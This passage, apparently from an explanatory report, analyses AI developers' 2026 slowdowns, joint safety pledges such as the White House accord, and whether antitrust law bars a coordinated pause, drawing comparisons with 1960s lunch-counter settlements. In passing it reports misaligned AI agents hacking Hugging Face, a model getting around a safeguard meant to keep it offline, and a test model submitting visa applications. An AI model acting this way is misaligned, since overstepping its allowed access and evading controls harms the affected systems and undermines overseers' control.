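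Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its first public sale of shares less than two weeks earlier (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). When the market opened after the announcement, the shares rose about 7 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Parekh, citing Reuters, gives a rise of about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. An earlier scenario on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, included a guess that a safety halt would cost the company perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. But that halt had no end date, and Anthropic imposed it because it could no longer show that its models were safe.

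One morning's trading is weak evidence that the delay was good for the company, or even harmless. The shares were already volatile. They had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, and Parekh's figures imply that they had recovered to about $91.50 before the announcement, a rise of at least 10 percent. Investors could also have bought the shares because of weekend rumors, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that its AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the price suggests that shareholders did not expect Anthropic to lose its position over a six-week delay.

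Sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* had argued in September that calls for a slowdown let developers look like champions of safety without doing much. After the November announcement, another LessWrong commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. It is hard for outsiders to tell. If the commenter is right, the chips were never idle and the delay set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Moving senior researchers to security work is a clearer loss, because they would otherwise have been building the next model.

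### How quickly a lead disappears

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up about half of a leader's advantage over its nearest American competitor and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers. If a leader alone stopped all progress for 60 to 90 days, it could lose most or all of a three-month lead. The actual waiting period would reduce the lead by less, since it restricts only one use of the newest model.

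These figures assume that everyone else keeps going at full speed. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was also slowing down, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to it. That makes 2026 a poor test of acting alone. The two companies had no agreement, but each slowed down during a few months when the other was also having safety problems.

The same delay also matters more as progress speeds up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company six weeks behind has a model that can handle tasks about three quarters as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same six weeks would leave it at less than 40 percent, a gap customers would surely notice even though they might have missed the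 smaller one.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that responsible conduct can also bring a company business. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says the same thing sometimes happens with customers and the media, and calls the process a "race to the top".

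This would lower the cost of conceding alone, and a firm could even gain from some concessions. Hotels that welcomed Black guests in the Green Book years had a similar advantage, since they could charge more while few others served those guests. In both cases the advantage shrinks when competitors follow. A researcher who joined Anthropic for its embedded evaluators would have less reason to choose it once OpenAI had them too. Amodei wants competitors to follow, so he would count that as a success, but a company that cared only about profit might prefer to remain the only one with embedded evaluators.

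The evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, and he gives no figures for how many candidates or customers chose Anthropic for this reason. There are some signs that he is right. In September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the two companies as competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable product.

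But a good reputation can raise expectations. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more capable AI. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before.

The race to the top probably works best for concessions that require little sacrifice and are easy to see, such as audits and published risk reports. It did not get OpenAI to hold back ChatGPT in 2022. Amodei says it works better for a company in the lead, because a leader can pull others along more strongly. A long delay would use up that lead and some of the company's influence over others. He admits a tension, because staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

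### How this differs from a lunch counter

Curly Harris feared that white customers would object to the concession itself. An AI company's customers mostly don't object to a safety audit or a slower training schedule, though some may dislike safeguards that block legitimate work. They leave if a competitor has a better model, so the company's loss depends on how fast competitors improve and how long the concession lasts. The loss starts near zero and grows with every week that rivals keep training, whereas Harris's would have come mainly in the first weeks, as customers changed their habits. This is one reason it is hard to estimate the loss from a long pause using the short pauses of 2026.

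It also means that more of what a developer loses is *R*. If its competitors stopped at the same time, they would have no better model to attract its customers, and the companies' ranking would stay roughly the same.

A store that lost customers to Kress could hope to win them back when Kress integrated. A developer that falls behind may find it harder to recover, because companies increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Suppose two developers follow the same path six weeks apart. Even if both later go at full speed, the second stays six weeks behind, and the difference between their models grows as progress accelerates. So far no lead has been permanent, and the American companies are within a few months of each other. But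 nobody knows whether leads will still be temporary when AI does most of the research.

Harris could name all the stores that might take his customers, and they were within walking distance. Some of an AI developer's competitors are in China, where American campaigners and regulators have little influence. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot take back once people have copied them. A company that pauses alone therefore risks losing ground to competitors that no local settlement would include.

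These rivals partly depend on the leaders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing down American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less advanced work to steal and weaker models to use for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). It proposes rules for American companies in general. If only one company paused, Chinese developers would lose much less, since they could still copy its American competitors.

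## What have AI developers agreed or promised to do if their rivals do the same?

Curly Harris's offer in Greensboro specified which stores had to join him and what they all had to do. No frontier AI developer seems to have made such a specific offer to slow down. Several have published looser promises that depend on what their rivals do. In September 2026, six companies signed a joint safety accord at the White House, but it does not limit how fast any of them may develop AI.

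### "We will if others do"

In June 2026 Anthropic stated that it expects to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. This resembles Harris's offer but is much less definite. Anthropic described what it expects to do without pledging to do it. It did not name the other developers, so it is unclear whether a Chinese company six months behind would have to slow down too. It also did not say how much they must slow down, so delaying one model by a month might or might not be enough. The slowdown must be verifiable, but nobody yet has the job of verifying it.

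If OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same statement, all three could keep waiting for one another, as Woolworth and Kress might have. A more usable promise would depend on rivals' signatures. For example, a developer could offer not to start a larger training run between March and June if four named competitors signed the same offer by the end of February. If the list included every company near the frontier, any one of them could block the agreement by refusing to sign.

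OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This promise depends on a rival's success, whereas Harris's depended on his rivals' willingness to make the same concession. OpenAI would have to judge for itself that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy, which companies in a close race are unlikely to do.

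### "We may relax if others do not"

Company safety policies contain the opposite kind of condition, under which a developer adopts a safeguard now but reserves the right to weaken it if rivals do without. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, has allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

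In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought all developers should do. It dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, but kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company with a lead can wait for a while without being overtaken, so Anthropic limited this promise to when a delay would hurt it least.

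A merchant with a clause like OpenAI's would have desegregated his counter on Tuesday and kept the right to resegregate it if Kress stayed segregated. Such a clause makes going first less risky, because the merchant loses trade to Kress only until he reverses his decision. It may also discourage rivals from holding out. Promises to match any competitor's price can discourage price cuts in a similar way, since a shop gains little from a cut that its competitors will copy. A developer would likewise gain less from skipping safeguards to release a model sooner if OpenAI could then speed up too.

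But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a competitor releases a similar model at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 and still be stricter than the competitor, and any other company with a similar clause could do the same. The requirement to announce any reduction is valuable because it gives campaigners and customers a chance to object before the lower level becomes normal.

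### Employees ask first

The first big joint move of 2026 came from employees of AI companies, more than 1,100 of whom signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

The letter was like a petition from the waitresses and clerks asking the city to help all the stores desegregate. It committed no company to anything and set no date. It may still have made an agreement easier to reach by showing each chief executive that many people in the industry wanted a slower pace, much as the go-betweens in Galveston told each manager what the others were willing to do. The signers can also add to the pressure later, since AI companies compete hard for researchers.

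### September 12

Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that a more capable group of AI agents, as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could have done catastrophic damage.

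Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He did not propose to stop training. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the danger.

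His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its competitors did, though Amodei wanted governments to make them match it. He left limits on pace to the second step, which he said needed coordination across the industry and, for some legally difficult forms, government support. So Anthropic committed unconditionally to the concession that would lose it little to rivals, but would make the one that could lose it a great deal only if they did the same. Harris made a similar distinction. He had always sold goods to Black customers, whatever Kress did, but he would not be the only one to serve them at the counter.

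*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. and drew three replies that day. An hour later Elon Musk of xAI, who had signed the 2023 call for a pause, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct".

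The turning point in Galveston came when one manager said he would desegregate if the others would. The September exchange could have had the same effect, since the leaders of four fierce competitors told one another in public that they favored a slower pace. But the Galveston managers were discussing a specific act, and they soon had written terms and a date. None of the four AI leaders said how much his company would slow down, when it would start or which others had to join. Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman's most concrete news that day was that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

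The companies were also under political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. A harsh law is a disruption cost, and unlike a sit-in at one store, it would have hit all the American developers at once, so each had a reason to settle at the same time as the others.

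David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, wrote that night that OpenAI and Anthropic should pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks had a point, because a company that never intends to slow down can safely promise to do so if everyone else does. But he was asking the two companies to slow down while others might not, which they had said was too costly. Refusing would not prove that they were insincere, any more than it would have for Harris.

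A fairer test would have been to ask all four to sign the same dated commitment, but agreements among competitors raise antitrust questions, and the exchange itself later led to a lawsuit. Amodei also thought American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers without falling behind. That limits how long they could slow down, but it would not have stopped the four from agreeing on a short slowdown.

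### The White House accord

On September 29, 17 days after the exchange, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document at the White House. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), though most people call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to use it on the same day.)

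Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The signatories included all four companies whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace on September 12.

The signatories agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

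| Layer | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
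| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and that they were committed to them either way.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood "that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord also names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026).

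### Does the accord limit pace?

None of the four layers caps the size of a training run, requires a wait between models or restricts the use of AI to build better AI. A company could meet all its commitments while training its next model twice as fast as planned. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

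The accord could slow companies down indirectly. Monitoring models during training takes computing power that a company could otherwise use for research. A board committee might refuse to release a model until engineers fix a flaw the auditor found. But the signatories did not agree to stop training or delay a release while they fix a problem, so each company decides how long to wait.

Amodei and Huang seem to have understood the accord differently. Huang told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that the developers were "moving together as one". Amodei said that how to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion, which suggests he didn't think the accord had settled the question he had raised two weeks earlier.

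Developers needed a joint agreement on audits and internal controls less than they needed one on pace. Several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). A company that already had them was agreeing only to continue them.

That comparison is a little unfair, since having a safeguard is different from having an outsider check whether it works. OpenAI had a system that was supposed to keep its models off the internet, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around it. An auditor might have found the weakness first. A joint promise also protects each company from being the only one whose auditor finds something embarrassing. But the companies can get all these benefits from better safety checks without slowing down.

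### How the moves compare with a merchants' settlement

Galveston's written terms are a useful standard because they covered nearly everything the stores needed to agree on.

| | Galveston, 1960 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | September 12 exchange | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Nine businesses, with two more not ready | No companies | Leaders of four developers | Six companies |
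| **Date** | April 5 | None | None | None at signing |
| **Trigger** | The other managers' agreement | None | None stated | None |
| **Visible compliance** | Anyone could sit down and order | Nothing to check | Nothing specific to check | Some steps visible, audit findings perhaps not |
| **Go-between** | A committee of eleven white residents | None needed | None | Zuckerberg and the White House |
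| **Who can renew the pressure** | The Black committee and the students | The employees who signed | Congress and campaigners | A government task force, Congress and campaigners |

The accord includes the four developers that endorsed pacing, as well as Meta. Nvidia is an unusual member because it mainly sells chips to the others and would lose sales if they slowed down together. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the meeting but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. No Chinese developer signed either. These absences do little harm to an agreement on audits, since few customers will leave a company because it has an auditor, but they would be a bigger problem for an agreement on pace.

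The accord has no trigger because no company's promise depends on another's. Its opening makes "every company" responsible for "its own technology", and the signatories committed to the four layers whether or not a law required them. This avoids a deadlock in which each company waits for the others to act. It also means that Google would have to keep its promise even if Meta never hired an auditor, although this would probably matter little to Google because so little is at stake.

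Zuckerberg, like the Kress manager in Corpus Christi, brought his own competitors together. He began thinking about the pact at a White House state dinner the week before, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Stan reports that the dinner was for Xi Jinping, China's leader, and that Zuckerberg pitched the idea there before drafting the text. A draft by a competitor is likely to contain only what that competitor can accept. Zuckerberg was not one of the four leaders who had endorsed a slower pace on September 12, which may help explain why the accord leaves pace out. The White House also had reasons to leave it out, since Trump opposed new federal legislation and wanted the companies to police themselves. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

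In Galveston, the Black committee was a party to the agreement, and the students could protest again once its month-long truce ended. No campaigners signed the White House accord, so they can protest whenever they like, but they have no agreed role in judging whether the companies have kept their word, which was left to the government. If members of Congress treat the accord as a substitute for a law, it will also have reduced the pressure that led the companies to agree, and it lacks the end date that made the Galveston truce tolerable.

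### From signing to deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work on AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that its leaders would include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

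*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate inadequate repairs or late incident reports. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They planned a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, and a working group on the accord. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

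The accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when the six companies met the task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

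These deadlines make the accord more like a merchants' settlement, because all six companies have the same dates and outsiders will be able to see on January 1 which of them have announced a plan. But Black customers in Galveston could sit down and eat on April 5, 1960, while the AI companies will only have hired auditors to start checking by December 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so all six could meet the January deadline with quite different levels of protection.

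### More pledges, with different members

Developers signed two further sets of promises that autumn. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral joined President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms for their models. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call had no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A shutdown mechanism would make a pause easier to carry out, but promising to have one does not commit a developer to using it.

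In early December several developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI development. The talks began after King Charles III invited people to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. The foundation resembles the Galveston lawyer or the San Antonio clergy more than Zuckerberg did, because it does not compete with the companies it brought together.

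The table shows which companies backed each move. Reports of the last two moves may not name every signatory, so a dash there does not prove that a company did not sign.

| | Endorsed pacing, September 12 | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | Yes | – | – |
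| Meta | – | Yes | – | – |
| Nvidia | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Microsoft | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | – | – | Yes | – |

Microsoft signed two of the later pledges, which suggests that it was not opposed to joint promises in general. When several agreements overlap, a company can also sign only the ones that require the least of it and still appear cooperative. Merchants in Galveston did not have that choice because there was only one list, with one date.

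The slowdowns of autumn 2026 happened outside all of these agreements. OpenAI slowed because of its own safety problems, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining run without waiting for a competitor to do the same. This partly meets Sacks's dare. Google, Meta and SpaceX had signed the same accord and could have trained at full speed throughout both delays without breaking it.

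## Does antitrust law forbid developers to agree on a slowdown?

An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to train or release models more slowly would probably break American antitrust law, which forbids firms to combine to restrict competition. Any of them may slow down alone, for any reason, but a developer that concedes this way loses more to rivals than it would under an agreement. On September 18, 2026, six days after the leaders of four companies said publicly that they favored a slower pace, four of their customers sued.

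### What Section 1 forbids

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any contract, since a café that agrees to buy all its bread from one baker has agreed not to buy from the others. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A court asks three questions, in this order:

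1. **Did separate firms agree?** The agreement need not be written or legally binding. An understanding is enough, even one that a jury has to infer from what the firms did.
2. **Is it a type of agreement that is always illegal?** The per se rule condemns agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, without hearing their justification.
3. **If not, is it unreasonable?** Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition. The firms can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have had the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

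Plaintiffs lose most cases under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

If an illegal agreement harms someone's business or property, they can sue for three times their losses plus legal fees. Each firm in the agreement can be liable for the whole sum. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges, though it usually reserves them for clear violations such as secret price-fixing. Felstead points out that state attorneys general can bring their own cases whatever the federal government decides, so support from federal officials would not fully protect firms that agreed to a pause.

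A company's lawyers may advise against an agreement that courts would uphold, because getting a ruling could take years. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers from working together on safety, even if their fears are unfounded.

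### Football on television and the price of engineers

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that limits on output among competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". The National Collegiate Athletic Association had capped how many times each college's football team could appear on television, and two universities that wanted to sell more games sued. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could count as such a limit, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

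But the Court judged the colleges under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, because a football league needs some joint rules to have anything to sell. The association still lost, because its plan led to fewer televised games and higher prices without making college football any better. AI developers would find it hard to claim even that exception to the per se rule, because they already sell competing models without any joint rules about how often to improve them.

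It is unclear whether slower improvement counts as a limit on output. If four companies agreed to hold back finished models, they would fairly clearly be limiting output, but an agreement to do research more slowly is less familiar. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, but they settled before any court decided whether that was illegal. The Supreme Court has said that judges should apply the per se rule only to kinds of agreement they know well from experience. A court could therefore choose the rule of reason for an AI slowdown, at least if the companies had written safety tests into the agreement.

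Developers would then want to argue that the slowdown prevents disasters, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a serious obstacle to that defense. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges dangerous. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition is good for buyers, so a trade group could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful in its own trade.

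The argument for pacing is very close to the engineers' argument. Amodei and others say that competition pushes developers to build models faster than they can make them safe, so developers should compete less on speed. They may well be right about AI, but the Court ruled against the engineers without saying they were wrong about bridges. It said that the Sherman Act does not let firms decide among themselves to compete less.

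Felstead sees some room for a different result. The worst risks from AI fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and a court might be more lenient toward a pause that starts only when a model fails a test and is checked by outside monitors. The companies could also argue that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. Unlike the engineers' defense, this argument rests on a benefit to competition in the ordinary sense, but it supports common safety standards better than it supports a general slowdown.

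### A letter to eight film distributors

In 1934 the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to the eight big film distributors. His first-run theaters charged 40 cents or more, and he wanted to stop cheaper theaters from showing the same films later for 15 cents. He asked each distributor to require those theaters to charge at least 25 cents and to ban double features there. Every copy of the letter was addressed to all eight distributors. The distributors then did most of what he asked in several Texas cities, though nobody could produce evidence that they had discussed it with each other.

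In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that eight film distributors had conspired to impose conditions on cheaper theaters. It was enough that they joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". The Court also noted that a distributor that imposed the conditions alone would have lost those theaters' business to the other seven, while all eight could expect to profit if they acted together. The justices took this as a sign that none would have acted without confidence that the others would join.

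The same reasoning explains collective settlements. A distributor's *R* was high, so it would act only alongside others. A movement can use a high *R* to explain why firms need an agreement, and a plaintiff can use it to argue that firms that acted together must have had one.

Firms may still do the same thing at the same time, as long as each decides for itself. A cinema in the Baltimore suburbs sued the film distributors after every one of them refused it first-run films. The distributors won in 1954 because each had a good reason of its own to prefer downtown theaters. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that the regional phone companies had all stayed out of each other's territories. They quoted one chief executive as saying publicly that competing there might make a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because a complaint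 has to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct that each firm could have chosen alone is not enough.

The slowdowns of August 2026 look lawful by this standard. OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own security incidents, which gave each company sufficient reason to slow down regardless of what the other did. A developer may also lawfully decide to slow down after seeing a rival do so, as Baltimore's department stores followed Hutzler's.

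### Why the merchants had less to fear

The Galveston managers had an agreement with written terms and a shared date, so a plaintiff could easily have proved the first element of a Section 1 claim, that an agreement existed. Yet nobody seems to have brought such a case over any of the lunch-counter settlements.

The big difference between the merchants' agreement and a pause is that the merchants expanded output, while AI developers would make and sell less than they otherwise would, at least for a time. After April 5, 1960, the stores served more people than before, at the same prices, and any store was still free to sell as many sandwiches as it could.

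The stores did give up one way of competing, since they could no longer attract white customers by offering a segregated counter. A lawyer could have argued, correctly in a narrow sense, that they had agreed to withdraw a product some people wanted. But it would have been strange to read the Sherman Act as protecting a store's right to compete by refusing to serve people, and a court applying the rule of reason would have seen that the agreement brought new customers to the counter without raising prices.

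Some of the merchants' other agreements were closer to a restraint on output. San Antonio's managers first agreed to refuse Black customers, which limited sales. Atlanta's settlement made Black customers wait half a year, and any store willing to open its counter in April had to wait for the others. That delay resembles a joint pause more than anything else in the merchants' history.

Antitrust law exists largely to protect customers' freedom to switch to a competitor with a better model, because that freedom pushes companies to improve. A slowdown agreement removes what developers see as an unfair penalty for being careful, but it also removes subscribers' reason to expect a better product.

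### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

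The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly than they would have under competition. They do not say the safety concerns are fake. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and named executives' public statements, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

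| Date in 2026 | Statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| July | AI company employees write of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination had begun to take shape |
| September 12 | Amodei's essay calls for a slower pace across the industry | Offer |
| September 12 | Altman, Musk and Hassabis reply in support | Acceptance |
| September 14 | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption | Intent to go ahead despite the legal risk |
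| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says it has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs say no such waiver exists and treat the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the case as pro-safety, saying AI could spin out of control and "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies settle safety in private agreements. That argument fits oddly with the damages claim, which alleges that the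 injury is AI improving too slowly.

The plaintiffs ask for a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement. The damages would go to subscribers, and the injunction could stop the companies from coordinating their pace of development in future.

The claims in the suit remain allegations. The four companies did not immediately comment on it. No judge had certified the proposed class by early October, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. By early December, there seem to have been no reports of a formal answer, a motion to dismiss or a ruling. That would not be unusual, because defendants who waive formal service have 60 days to respond, and the two sides often agree on more time.

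### Did the replies make an agreement?

The plaintiffs' best precedent is *Interstate Circuit*, because Amodei publicly invited his competitors to act together, each of them knew the others had read the invitation, and three answered favorably within hours. The employees' letter also helps the plaintiffs, because it suggests that no developer would want to slow down alone. Lehane's remark means that at least three of the companies had also been talking privately.

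*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, a commentary that Hetzscholdt (2026) had ChatGPT write, adds that the plaintiffs allege the companies have had a working group since July. If that is accurate, the complaint goes further than the one in *Twombly*, where the phone companies had simply stayed out of each other's territories. But rivals can meet to compare tests for dangerous capabilities, or to warn each other about a security flaw, without agreeing on how fast to train. Lehane's remark does not show which kind of talks these were.

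The weakness is that the replies contained so little. The film distributors knew the exact ticket price they were supposed to impose and imposed it, whereas Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's general direction without committing to anything. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman made one definite promise that day, to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators. Embedding evaluators doesn't limit output.

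Altman's later remark about not waiting for an exemption is also ambiguous. He said OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence", which could equally mean a joint slowdown or audits that OpenAI could arrange by itself. Asking for a waiver is also weak evidence of guilt, because a company that wanted to know whether something was legal before doing it would ask too.

A judge could reasonably let the case proceed because of the private talks, or dismiss it because nobody has identified anything the companies agreed to do. SpaceXAI seems to have the easiest defense, since Lehane did not mention the company. If the case survives, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and training schedules, which would be far better evidence than the executives' public statements.

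An invitation to collude that nobody accepts does not violate Section 1, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still challenge it under a different law, which private plaintiffs cannot use. In 2006 the FTC settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a conference call the terms on which the company would stop a price war with its only rival. A chief executive who announced exactly how much a company would slow down if named competitors did the same would be taking a similar risk.

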